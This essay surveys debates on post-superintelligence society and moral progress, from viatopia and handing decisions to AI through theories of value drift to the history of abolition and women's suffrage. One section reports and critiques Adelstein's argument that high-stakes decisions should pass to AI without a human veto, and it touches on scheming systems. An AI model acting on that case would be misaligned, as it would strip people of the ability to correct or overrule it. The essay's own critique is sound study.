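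A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with an even chance of such an outcome and an even chance of a worthless one would just qualify. For people who doubt that anyone can measure value this way, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, a test the even-chance society would fail.

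The long reflection is one form that a viatopia could take, but MacAskill no longer wants to assume it must be long, because superintelligence could do so much thinking in a short time. A million AI systems working for a week would together do about 19,000 years of work. This argument is most convincing for what Torges calls learning, and much less so for becoming. MacAskill's own conditions include people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, which people would have to develop at roughly their usual speed.

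His conditions are also in tension. He wants to keep options open, but he also wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A constitution that protects open debate from would-be dictators would also be hard for later generations to replace if they thought of something better. This mild form of lock-in may be worth accepting, but the people who write the constitution would have to choose it before the reflection it protects has got very far.

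### Handing over the decisions

In the interview that Forethought published in September 2026, Adelstein argued that people should hand high-stakes decisions to AI because this is the most likely route to a great future. Voters might elect AI representatives, or countries might give political rights to digital minds, which could then outvote humans because there would be so many more of them.

Bentham's Bulldog argues in the earlier essay that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, since designers could build them with morality in mind, whereas humans evolved without that aim. They could also be more intelligent, and quick enough to deal with threats that develop faster than a person could read about them. He would first want strong evidence that the systems were not scheming, were good at philosophy, and had preferences that were stable but open to good reasons. They would also need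 a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

The most important part of Adelstein's case is his argument against letting people take AI advice but keep the final say. He argues that people would accept the advice they liked and reject the rest, so they would keep the errors they were most attached to. If an AI system told them that the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency, he thinks, they would probably ignore it. He compares a human veto to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. He guesses that a future nobody steers by moral values would have less than a tenth of the value of one based on a compromise among reasonable moral theories. If that is even roughly right, a human veto would lose a great deal of value.

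The chess comparison leaves out that people know Carlsen is good because he wins. The best reply to Adelstein is that people would have no such evidence in the cases where handing over decisions matters most. Suppose that a system with a spotless record of running companies recommends clearing the rainforests to spare the animals in them from suffering, and no philosopher can fault its argument. It might recommend this because it has real moral insight, or because its training made it give slightly too much weight to pain, and people couldn't tell which from its years of profitable management.

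Adelstein would like an early handoff to be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention. But the people who would have ignored the advice about rainforests could then call a convention to stop the clearing. If the handoff is reversible, amateurs can still veto the system's decisions, and if it isn't, people need to have judged the system correctly the first time. Adelstein replies that leaving power with humans is risky too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. That is true and a good reason to want AI advice, but it doesn't make it any easier to recognise a system that should have the final say.

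It is also unclear why people who ignore an AI system's moral advice would agree to be governed by it. Adelstein points out that people willingly leave the future to later generations whose values will differ from theirs, and that a chief executive may hand over to a more capable successor. But parents bring up the next generation, so they can influence its values. And if governments handed power to AI systems because capable systems gave them an advantage, they would be selecting for capability, and not necessarily for moral reflection.

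One reader of Forethought's newsletter had a more immediate worry, that companies and states can rewrite an AI system but not a voter, and that if digital minds could vote, their owners could make millions more of them. Adelstein answered that systems under the sway of corporations presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that an owner could build virtuous systems, wait until they were in power, and then change them. Adelstein's essay proposes some safeguards, such as an international project to build the systems or a rule that models from rival companies must agree before anyone acts, but these would have to hold for as long as the systems governed.

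Some critics would object even to an AI that always decided well. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that judges, doctors and citizens owe certain decisions to other people, and that outsourcing them risks degrading the dignity of everyone involved, even if the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. For example, a defendant may reasonably want a person to look at him before sending him to prison. Adelstein, however, thinks it plausible that taking part in decisions matters only because it leads to better ones. Susienka's argument is more persuasive for prison sentences than for the allocation of distant galaxies, which involves no defendant.

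These objections are weakest against Adelstein's point about speed. When a cyberattack spreads in seconds, people can decide in advance what they want a system to protect, let it act, and examine the results afterwards. Handing over such decisions wouldn't improve anyone's values, but it could keep a society safe while its members argued about other decisions.

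## Whether changes in values have a direction

People who hope that AI will speed up moral progress assume that moral change has a direction. If values only drift, a technology that speeds up moral change will just make them drift faster. Philosophers who think that values do have a direction attribute this to reasoning, moral truth or the way institutions work. The opposite view is that values drift mostly aimlessly, and that the change looks like progress only because people judge the past by the values they ended up with.

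### Giving reasons to strangers

The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that the moral circle has grown from the family and tribe to the nation and race, and is beginning to take in all of humanity. Evolution can explain the original small circle, since people who helped relatives, or others who would return the favour, tended to leave more descendants. Singer thinks reasoning explains why the circle grew.

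His argument starts with disputes inside a small group. Suppose that a hunter takes the largest share of a deer and the others object. "Because I want it" gives them no reason to agree, so he has to offer a reason that could persuade them, such as that he tracked the deer for two days. But that reason applies to anyone who does the same, so next month it may entitle his rival to the largest share. By justifying himself this way, the hunter accepts that his interests count for no more than anybody else's in the group.

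Then he meets another tribe. He wants to say that their hunger matters less because they aren't his people, but they could say the same about his. He has already given up "because it's me" as a reason, so he has no good ground for using "because it's us". The same question arises about nations, races and species, and Singer holds that stopping at the human species is as arbitrary as stopping at one's own race. He thinks we can justify stopping only once the circle includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it to settle a quarrel can't tell in advance how far it will take them.

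The argument is weakest where it moves from the group to the stranger. The hunter has to satisfy his own band because he will need their help, but he doesn't have to satisfy a tribe he can defeat. A principle can also apply to everyone without being impartial. "Parents should feed their own children first" favours nobody by name, and neither does "people should look after their own tribe first". Two tribes could accept these principles and go on ignoring each other's interests, so consistency alone doesn't lead to impartiality.

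Singer's argument is more convincing as a description of a pressure on people's values. People who have to deal with strangers and answer their complaints will find it harder to ignore their interests. Pigs can't complain, so they depend on people to exert this pressure on their behalf.

### Liberal values as a discovery

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) infers the cause of changes in values from the historical record. He is a moral realist who thinks the true values are liberal in a broad sense: people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. He argues that attitudes toward war, torture, slavery, women's suffrage, segregation, democracy and empire have all become more liberal, and he finds it difficult to think of an issue on which they have moved the other way.

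Huemer gives three reasons why changes in values aren't a "random walk". The changes fit together, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. As an example of views that don't fit together, he invents "schliberalism", which holds that fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and breaking promises is permissible. By contrast, someone who believes that people are equals has a reason to oppose slavery, segregation and conquest, so the decline of all three probably has a single cause. Huemer argues that if each change had its own unrelated cause, such as industry making slavery unprofitable, it would be a remarkable coincidence that so many practices became more liberal at about the same time.

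His own explanation is that people have gradually come to see moral truths through the same capacity for reasoning that they use in mathematics, but that emotion, upbringing and self-interest often lead them astray. Few people can accept an idea very far from what their society believes, though some can go a little further than their neighbours. For example, John Locke argued that the state should tolerate other religions, but he would not extend this to atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, a later generation could see that atheists deserved toleration too.

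Huemer argues that reformers succeed because people who recognize a common error tend to be less biased than those who don't, and so argue better. They are also more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders. Moral truth therefore doesn't need causal power to explain history. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they believe to be unjust, then the injustice of a practice makes its abolition predictable.

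Writers and professors can spread bad ideas just as effectively as good ones. Many educated reformers of the early twentieth century supported eugenics. So Huemer's process leads towards the truth only if reformers are less biased than other people on moral questions. He expects them to be, because people differ in every other mental ability. He adds that liberal beliefs don't look like products of bias, since they oppose the favouritism towards one's own group that both evolution and culture encourage. An anti-realist could agree with nearly all of this. Perhaps reformers are more reflective than other people and notice that their neighbours' values contradict one another, which would give moral change a direction even if there were no moral truths.

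### Institutions that keep what works

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer argues that social change is biased in favour of moral improvement. Although "teleology" usually implies that history is heading for a goal, he rejects any final goal. He explains the bias through cultural evolution, in which people try different practices, copy some more than others, and pass the results on. He argues that the filters on what each generation takes from the last tend to favour morally better norms.

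Moral improvements come from several sources. When a few people live in a new way and no disaster follows, others can see that the old rule was unnecessary. Scientists refute false claims about differences between groups, and social movements demand equal rights. As societies grow, more people share in the benefits of cooperation, which reduces prejudice against outsiders.

Institutions then preserve the gains. Sauer places moral progress mainly in institutions rather than individual minds, so progress doesn't require each generation to be wiser than its parents. A judge who has never thought hard about torture still has to throw out a confession that the police obtained through it.

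Sauer takes his slogan from Ralph Waldo Emerson, who wrote that things refuse to be mismanaged for long. One of Emerson's examples is that juries won't convict if the criminal code is too bloody. Jurors could filter out such laws because the courts needed their cooperation, but a bad practice can last much longer if its victims have no way to make it fail. Sauer's mechanisms should therefore work best for workers and voters, and worst for animals, or for AI systems that might have interests but whose developers have trained them never to refuse.

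Sauer and Huemer also disagree about the values of early societies. Huemer thinks that these values were very mistaken and varied widely, and that realism explains why societies' values have been converging. Sauer argues that human societies have shared basic values all along, so there is no convergence for realism to explain.

### Values that rest on mistakes

A simpler reason to expect a direction is that many terrible practices seem to have rested on mistakes, and mistakes tend to be discovered eventually. If most bad values rest on mistakes, values can improve as knowledge grows, and reflection would correct most of what is wrong with them.

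In the clearest case, which C. S. Lewis discussed, people in England stopped executing witches when they no longer believed in them. Lewis thought that if people really had sold themselves to the devil and were using his powers to kill their neighbours, everybody would still want to execute them. He concluded that, just as a man isn't humane for setting no mousetraps when he believes there are no mice in the house, a society that spares witches because it doesn't believe in them has made no moral advance.

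So the more moral change has come from correcting factual mistakes, the stronger the case that practices have a direction, and the weaker the case that values do. Evidence may also correct fewer of these mistakes than one might hope, because people may hold on to a false belief for as long as they profit from it. A planter who profited from slavery, for example, had a strong motive to believe that the people he enslaved were content, despite evidence to the contrary all around him.

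### How wandering looks from the end

The drift view rests mainly on the circularity problem. Almost any path of moral change would look like progress to the people at its end, because they would judge it by the values they ended up with. This form of the problem can be called the selection argument.

A small model shows how strong this effect is. Imagine a society with views on a hundred yes-or-no moral questions. In each generation, every answer has a 5% chance of flipping for no reason at all, so nothing ever improves. Now let the present generation grade its ancestors by its own answers. The expected score for people who lived *t* generations ago is ½(1 + 0.9^*t*):

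| Generations ago | Agreement with the present |
|---|---|
| 40 | 51% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |

Graded by the present's answers, the oldest generation scores barely better than chance, and scores then rise steadily to 100%. The rise is faster towards the end, at about 11 points between twenty and ten generations ago and about 33 points since. Aimless change could therefore look like the acceleration Huemer observes in the liberal trend over the last two centuries. Graded instead by the answers of forty generations ago, the present would score 51%, and the same history would look like a long decline.

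None of this shows that values have actually wandered. To find out, one needs a scale that doesn't move, such as the murder rate or the number of democracies. (Present values still influence which scales people choose.)

Suppose that in each generation a coin toss decides whether a society takes one step towards equality or one step away from it. After a hundred tosses, it will typically be about ten steps from where it started, with about 55 steps in one direction and 45 in the other. Random change can therefore add up to a large shift. A society with a slight tendency towards equality, say a 55% chance of moving that way at each step, would on average also finish ten steps closer to equality. An observer who knew only where a society ended up couldn't tell whether it had such a tendency or had moved towards equality by chance.

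A hundred independent societies would be enough to settle whether values tend to change in one direction. If there were no tendency, about half the societies would end up ahead of where they started, but if there were one, more than 80 probably would. Huemer's observation that nearly every society has moved the same way is therefore the most important of his three reasons, though it is much weaker evidence if the societies were copying one another.

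### A culture that nothing corrects

The economist Robin Hanson thinks changes in values have mostly had no direction. He said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*) that people who live to be old find that even their culture's apparently deepest values have changed. In his essay *Our Big Oops*, he argues that nothing now keeps such changes on course.

Hanson compares recent cultural change to driving faster on a road with more bends, with worse steering. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which were reluctant to change and often suffered war, famine and disease. When one of them took up habits that weakened it, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, national cultures have absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single worldwide elite culture has come to dominate the nations. Cultures now rarely die, because of peace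 and wealth. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so cultures must adapt to conditions that keep changing. People also admire activists who push for large cultural changes, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether a culture will survive.

Hanson doesn't think cultural drift is a problem for technology or business. If a company tries a new way of making shoes and goes bankrupt, its competitors can learn from the failure. But a couple can't test a new norm about marriage by themselves, because a norm exists only if a whole community follows it. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* explains the comparison with biology behind this view. Hanson holds that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. With so few cultures left, there is little competition between them.

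Hanson calls the result cultural drift. Part of it is random, and part is a predictable return to the ways of foragers, which farming societies had suppressed. He thinks this return plausibly explains why people now have more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, dominance, work, religion and fertility. If he is right, many liberal changes do share a single cause, as Huemer argues, but it isn't moral truth. The decline in war fits this explanation badly, though. Huemer cites estimates that between 10% and 30% of people in primitive societies were killed by other people. If foragers were anywhere near that violent, a return to their ways wouldn't have made the world more peaceful.

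Hanson judges a culture by whether its habits help it last, which isn't a moral standard. A country that frees its slaves and then has fewer children has improved by Huemer's measure but may have declined by Hanson's. The two measures are connected in the long run, though, because values last only if there are people who hold them. Hanson expects the world's population to peak and shrink while small, insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling about every twenty years, take over. A group of 400,000 people growing at that rate would pass 13 billion in three centuries. Liberal values could then decline without anybody having refuted them, as long as the children of these groups kept their parents' beliefs.

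Sauer and Hanson both explain values by cultural evolution, but they disagree about whether its filters still work. Sauer thinks they do, because each generation chooses which values to keep and institutions store them. Hanson thinks the filter that mattered was the death of whole cultures, and that this filter has disappeared. It never favoured kindness, since a cruel people with good cavalry would have conquered a generous people with weak walls. Without it, values may drift, but people are also freer to adopt values because they find them right. Hanson's most direct remark about AI is that human-level systems would add to cultural selection only if they were free to evolve their own cultures.

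### Those who left the circle

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputes the claim that there has been a consistent trend. Gwern argues that people who see an expanding circle of moral concern count the beings added to it and forget those dropped from it.

The gods are the largest group to have lost moral consideration. Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan on the road and heard him complain that the city was neglecting him. The authorities listened respectfully and remedied the neglect. The dead have lost nearly as much. When William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, he provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and one of the college's main purposes was to pray for his soul. The biologist Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college whom Gwern quotes, reported that the college had one chaplain and no clerks left, and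 said only two prayers a year for Wykeham.

Other changes have gone back and forth. Some northern European peoples rarely used judicial torture until the Romans ruled them, gave it up after Roman rule ended, resumed it when their rulers revived Roman law, and later abolished it. Early Roman law required fathers to kill deformed infants. Later Roman law banned infanticide, but with little effect. Abortion has been permitted, banned and permitted again.

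Anyone who leaves out the gods on the grounds that Pan doesn't exist, and so nobody has wronged him, is leaving out a case where people only changed their minds about the facts. By the same rule, they should leave out any group that gained standing because people corrected a factual error about it. This would shorten the list of expansions, but probably not empty it, since many slaveholders knew that the people they owned could suffer.

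Singer has a better answer. His argument puts the boundary at the ability to feel, so the circle ought to shrink wherever it includes beings that feel nothing, such as the dead or a god who doesn't exist. This saves his argument but gives up the simple trend toward a wider circle. A circle that grows in some places and shrinks in others looks like progress only to someone who already accepts his boundary, which Wykeham wouldn't have. This is less of a problem for Sauer, because he treats the expanding circle as only one type of moral progress and often as a by-product of others.

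Gwern also finds it odd that anyone could predict moral progress, since people who could see where morality was going would presumably adopt those views now, just as someone who knew a coin was about to land tails would stop guessing heads. But Huemer's account of Locke suggests that people may be able to see roughly where the next step leads and still find it too far from the views and practices around them to take.

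### Wrongs nobody has noticed

Even if values have a direction, they may still have a long way to go. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that present-day Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible. He assumes moral realism and accepts that real progress has occurred, so he isn't defending the drift view.

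Williams's first argument is inductive. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Almost every other society has had blind spots as bad, and many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were acting well. Williams thinks it would be naive to suppose that his own generation is the exception. The first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) connects this with Huemer's optimism by arguing that if people are getting better, they are probably still doing terrible things that they haven't improved enough to recognise.

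The other argument is about probability. A society could be badly wrong about prisons, abortion, animals, world poverty, future generations and much else. Suppose somebody is 95% sure of their view on each of fifteen such questions, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all fifteen views are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so there is about a 54% chance that at least one is wrong.

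The result depends a lot on how the errors are related. If no two errors could occur together, the chance of at least one would rise to 75%. Williams points out that some errors exclude each other, since a society can't punish a crime both too harshly and too leniently. If the fifteen beliefs were either all true or all false, the chance would be only 5%. Beliefs that come from the same upbringing and the same habits of reasoning may well be wrong together, which would lower the chance. But the errors Williams has in mind would victimise about a million people a year, so even a 5% chance would be alarming.

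The inductive argument is weaker evidence of a direction than it seems. A society whose values changed at random would also condemn nearly all its ancestors, and its descendants would condemn it. A commenter on *the possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, an essay that discusses Williams's argument, objects that people in a hundred years may well condemn the present, but that there is no one true point of view from which to judge. Williams rules out this objection by assuming realism. Given that assumption, it makes sense to follow his advice to treat the search for moral mistakes as urgent and to keep enough money and flexibility in reserve to change course quickly after finding one.

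### Morality in safe places

Gwern also raises a serious difficulty for the view that reasoning drives moral change. Plato and Aristotle worked hard on ethics more than two thousand years ago, and Gwern asks why so much of the change came in the last few centuries if reasons were enough.

Buchanan and Powell take a position between the two views. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they argue that human morality is adaptively plastic, meaning that people with the same genes develop different moral attitudes in different surroundings. Plasticity of this kind also occurs in some water fleas, which grow protective spines if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, and save the resources if they don't.

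In people, the corresponding signs are violence from outsiders, infectious disease, scarcity, and a lack of institutions that let strangers cooperate peacefully. Where these are common, people tend to develop an exclusive morality, in which they are loyal to their group and suspicious of everyone else. An inclusive morality, which Buchanan and Powell compare to a luxury good, becomes possible when these conditions are rare.

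Safety removes an obstacle to inclusive values, but it takes arguments, movements and institutions to produce them. So Singer may be right about where reasoning leads, but people follow it there only when they feel safe enough. Athens, for example, had philosophers but also plague and frequent war. The theory also agrees with the drift view that nothing guarantees the direction of change, since the circle of moral concern can shrink again if the danger returns.

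Huemer rejects a similar idea. He sees no reason why evolution would make secure people liberal, and he notes that aristocrats were wealthy and secure but oppressed everyone else. In Buchanan and Powell's theory, the reason is that contact with strangers was dangerous where it brought raids and disease, and profitable where it brought trade. Aristocrats are harder to explain. It is plausible that they were rich but not safe, since they fought one another and feared revolts. But if defenders of the theory can say that any illiberal group was secretly afraid, no evidence could count against it. Testing the theory requires a measure of danger that doesn't depend on how people behave, such as the rate of infectious disease.

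Two of Gwern's examples fit the theory well. The United States hasn't executed anybody for treason in decades, and Gwern suspects that this is because the country is more secure, more than because it is more merciful. Benedict Arnold could have given the British a fort that opened the way to New York, and no modern traitor could do anything comparable. Americans also used to condemn waterboarding as torture, and hanged Japanese soldiers who used it in the Second World War. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials authorised it and denied that it was torture.

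On Buchanan and Powell's account, people become less generous towards outsiders when they feel threatened, and a politician can make them feel that way by describing harmless outsiders as invaders or vermin. Transformative AI could make a country much richer while its citizens lost their jobs, feared a rival's new weapons, or caught an engineered disease. An AI system that had just taken somebody's job would be an unusually threatening outsider. The theory therefore predicts that people would become less generous just when they had to decide what they owed to digital minds.

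Much would depend on how quickly hardship changed people's values. If values form mostly in childhood, adults who grew up in safety might keep theirs through a bad decade while their children's values suffered. If adults' values change within months, a crisis could undo a good deal of moral progress before people had time to debate it. Either way, protecting people's incomes and health early in the transition might do more for moral progress than better arguments would.

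### Where the predictions differ

The views make different predictions about societies that had little contact with one another. If people are discovering moral truths, or reasoning their way to the same conclusions, the values of separate societies should have changed in the same direction. On the drift view, their values should have changed in different directions and converged only after one society began to copy or conquer another. Buchanan and Powell would expect each society to become more inclusive as it became safe, whenever that happened.

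Reversals also provide evidence about whether changes in values have a direction. If values changed without direction, reversals should be nearly as common as advances, at any time and on any issue. Huemer allows for setbacks but expects societies to recover from them. Buchanan and Powell expect setbacks to cluster around wars, epidemics and economic collapse.

Another test is whether reflective people change their views first. Huemer expects them to reach the future majority's view early, even when doing so doesn't improve their reputation. A researcher could take a survey from fifty years ago, pick out the respondents who had thought hardest about each question, and see whether they were closer to today's opinion than other respondents of the same age and class. If opinion merely follows prestige, they should have been no closer, and opinion should have moved as quickly on questions where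 neither side had a good argument as on questions where one side did.

The views also lead to different forecasts for a decade of rapid change. Singer and Huemer give reason to expect that good arguments will keep persuading people, perhaps faster if AI helps people find them. In Sauer's theory, progress depends on whether courts, parliaments and the other institutions that preserve it survive the decade. Hanson would expect values to stray further, because the world would be changing faster without any increase in the selection that corrects them. Buchanan and Powell would expect the outcome to depend on how frightened people were.

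## How fast moral change has been

New laws have usually come decades after the first organised campaign for a moral change, and about a century or more after the first sustained argument for it. The table dates the stages of four such changes. A sustained argument means a published case about a practice in general, not a complaint about one cruel master. The date for practice is the first year when most of the people affected could use their new right.

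| Stage | Slavery (British Empire) | Votes for women (United States) | Same-sex relationships (United States) | Farmed animals (Europe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sustained argument | 1737 | 1790 | 1864 | About 270 (eating animals), 1964 (factory farms) |
| Organised campaign | 1787 | 1848 | 1950 | 1967 |
| Law | 1807 (trade), 1833 (slavery) | 1920 | 2003 (sex), 2015 (marriage) | No ban on factory farms; a ban on bare battery cages from 2012 |
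| Majority opinion | Perhaps the 1790s | Unknown | Early 2010s | For better protection, by 2015 |
| Practice | 1838 | 1920, but 1965 for many black women | 2015 | Worse than in 1900 |
| Years from campaign to main law | 46 | 72 | 65 | 59 so far |

The earliest arguments often came from another country. In Pennsylvania, Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen the plantations of Barbados, published his attack on slaveholders. The French mathematician Condorcet argued for women's votes, and the German lawyer Karl Heinrich Ulrichs defended same-sex love. Porphyry, a Greek philosopher in the Roman Empire, wrote a treatise against eating animals.

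### A slow campaign and a quick swing

American reformers demanded the vote for women at a convention in Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. Nobody knows when most Americans came to agree with them, because reliable opinion polls didn't exist until the 1930s. The change is easier to measure in Switzerland, where women's suffrage needed the approval of male voters. In 1959, 67% of them voted against giving women the vote in national elections. In 1971, 66% voted in favour. Support had doubled in twelve years, but the second vote came 181 years after Condorcet argued for women's suffrage.

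Opinion on same-sex marriage in the United States followed a similar course. In 1996, 27% of Americans thought it should be legal, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). By 2022, 71% did, a rise of 44 points in 26 years, or about 1.7 points a year. Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High* reports that support has stayed above 50% since the early 2010s. The Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal nationwide in June 2015.

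Gallup first asked about same-sex marriage 46 years after activists in Los Angeles founded the Mattachine Society, the first lasting American organisation for gay rights, so its polls cover only the last part of a much longer process. People often cite the 26-year shift in those polls as proof that moral change can be fast, but a society that starts with no campaign, and where hardly anyone has heard the argument, would probably need longer.

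### How Britain came to abolish slavery

People have had moral doubts about slavery for about as long as they have written about it. Roman lawyers held that it was contrary to natural law but customary among nations. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that before the eighteenth century such critics objected to particular practices in particular places. Enslaved people escaped and rebelled whenever they could, but no movement of free people had yet set out to end slavery everywhere.

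Doubts about slavery didn't lead to action by themselves. When Britons in the eighteenth century learnt what happened on slave ships, many were horrified but did nothing. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, regards this as normal, because people find it hard to live by their values and it is easier to justify an unpleasant practice than to work out how to stop it. He thinks historians have too often assumed that people's belief that slavery was wrong was enough to explain their actions.

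Quakers were among the first to act against slavery. They had owned slaves since they arrived in the Americas, but slavery conflicted with their distrust of violence and their unease about wealth. They also had no fixed creed or powerful hierarchy, so dissenters such as Lay were harder to silence. Giving up slaves became a way of showing what it meant to be a Quaker, and Quakers tried to persuade everyone else only later.

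The quarrel between Britain and its American colonies then made slavery a political issue. American patriots publicly blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for slavery, though neither side did much about it. In 1772, in the case of an enslaved man named James Somerset, an English court ruled that slaveholders couldn't ship enslaved people out of the country against their will. Many took this to mean that English law didn't recognise slavery at all. After Britain lost the war, its elite spent a few years wondering what had gone wrong with the empire, and some began to question the slave trade.

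In 1787, a small group in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Its most important member was Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties and hoped to make his name. He worked on little else for the next twenty years. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, and many stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Brown points out that signing a petition required very little of them, because the plantations were overseas and hardly any of them owned slaves.

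Parliament took much longer. A backlash against the French Revolution stalled the campaign in the 1790s. After Prime Minister William Pitt died in 1806, a government took office that included several longtime supporters of abolition. That government lasted about a year, and ending the slave trade was one of the few things its members could agree on.

The campaigners had expected slavery to decline once the trade stopped, and they waited about ten years before pressing for more. They began with a register of enslaved people, to catch smugglers. Next they called for planters to treat the enslaved less harshly, then for gradual emancipation, and only later for immediate emancipation. The planters had friends in government and helped write the rules meant to restrain them. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote, for reasons that had little to do with slavery, and the new Parliament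 abolished slavery in most of the empire the following year. It paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

Public opinion may have turned against the slave trade within a few years of 1787, but the law on slavery took 46 years to change. Campaigners spent much of that time waiting for changes of government that they could neither cause nor predict, such as the one that followed Pitt's death.

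### Whether abolition was likely

The historian Eric Williams made the best-known economic case that abolition was likely. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining support. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, explains that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits but the claim about ideology has held up better. The slave trade was flourishing when the movement against it began. Brown knows of no slaveholders anywhere in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

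A practice can pay the people who run it and still make everyone else poorer. Conversable Economist's *How Slavery Held Back Growth* (2026) compares slavery to organised crime, which can make its leaders rich without benefiting the local economy. Judging slavery's effect on growth requires asking how the economy would have done without it. If slavery did hold back growth, countries without it should eventually have become richer and stronger than countries with it, and might have pressured them to change. That would make abolition fairly likely in the long run, even if planters never wanted it.

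Brown thinks, however, that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite industrial machinery. Throughout history, owners have used slaves not only for field work but also as servants, soldiers, officials and victims of sexual exploitation. A machine that picks cotton replaces none of these other uses.

Other people credit the Enlightenment for abolition. Defenders of slavery had long argued that captives in a just war owed their captors their lives, so enslaving them was a kind of mercy. By the mid-eighteenth century, this argument had begun to look like a convenient fiction. People also came to admire strong feeling, which made it more respectable to show emotion over a pamphlet. Brown takes these changes more seriously now than he did when he wrote his book, but he still doesn't think they made abolition inevitable. He is even more skeptical of the idea that societies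 become kinder as they become richer, since the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery.

That book, Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), rejects economic determinism and links the move from antislavery sentiment to action with the crisis over America. William MacAskill relies on it heavily in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he argues that the end of slavery was not inevitable. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made in it. MacAskill calls it a moment of plasticity, when values were in flux and history could have gone several ways.

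Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says he isn't claiming that abolition was unlikely or highly contingent, only that it wasn't inevitable. The two statements are easier to reconcile if one separates the start of the movement from its success. In the interview, he said the most unlikely part was that a movement arose at all. Once it had, legislators became far more likely to attack slavery in some way, because a lobby was always ready to use the next opportunity. Brown also thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six.

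The dispute is hard to settle because there may be only one independent case to study. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. This seems a little too strong, since Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, seven years before the London society existed, and the people enslaved in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves by revolution. But neither case is strong evidence that slaveholding societies tend to abandon slavery. Pennsylvania had relatively few slaves and many antislavery Quakers, and the planters of Saint-Domingue still supported slavery when they were defeated.

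Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* makes a related objection, that MacAskill credits moral change with ending slavery and gives little attention to revolution, war or the buying off of slaveowners. Americans freed four million people between 1861 and 1865, which was extraordinarily fast, but they did so during a war that killed at least 600,000. Britain paid its slaveholders compensation. These histories matter for measuring the speed of moral change, because neither country had to wait for the people who profited from slavery to see that it was wrong before abolishing it.

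If the start of a movement is partly a matter of luck, the length of a campaign understates how long moral change takes. Suppose a movement against some wrong has a 5% chance of starting in any decade and then needs 50 years to succeed. The average wait for the movement to start is 200 years, so the whole process takes about 250. Making campaigns twice as fast would shorten the process by 25 years, while doubling the chance that a movement starts would shorten it by 100.

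New moral reform movements have probably become more likely, because reformers today have earlier movements to copy. Antislavery campaigners had almost none. Brown thinks the women's rights movement became far more likely after the campaign against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement helped make the gay rights movement possible.

### What people say about animals and what they eat

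Brown thinks eating meat is the best modern comparison with eighteenth-century attitudes to slavery. In his view, people know perfectly well that it is cruel and unnecessary, but do it because it's what people do.

Surveys give him some support. In the European Union's 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of respondents said that farmed animals should have better protection, compared with 82% in 2015. When the Sentience Institute, an American think tank, surveyed US adults in 2017, 49% supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. But only about one American adult in twenty is vegetarian or vegan, so most supporters of a slaughterhouse ban must have eaten meat themselves, and some probably hadn't thought about what a ban would mean.

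Factory farming did not exist in 1900, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year, or between eight and nine for every person alive.

Votes are better evidence of people's views than surveys, because voters might have to give something up if a law passes. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming. Those who ate chicken would have had to make a sacrifice themselves, whereas Britons who signed petitions against the slave trade were asking planters in Jamaica to make one.

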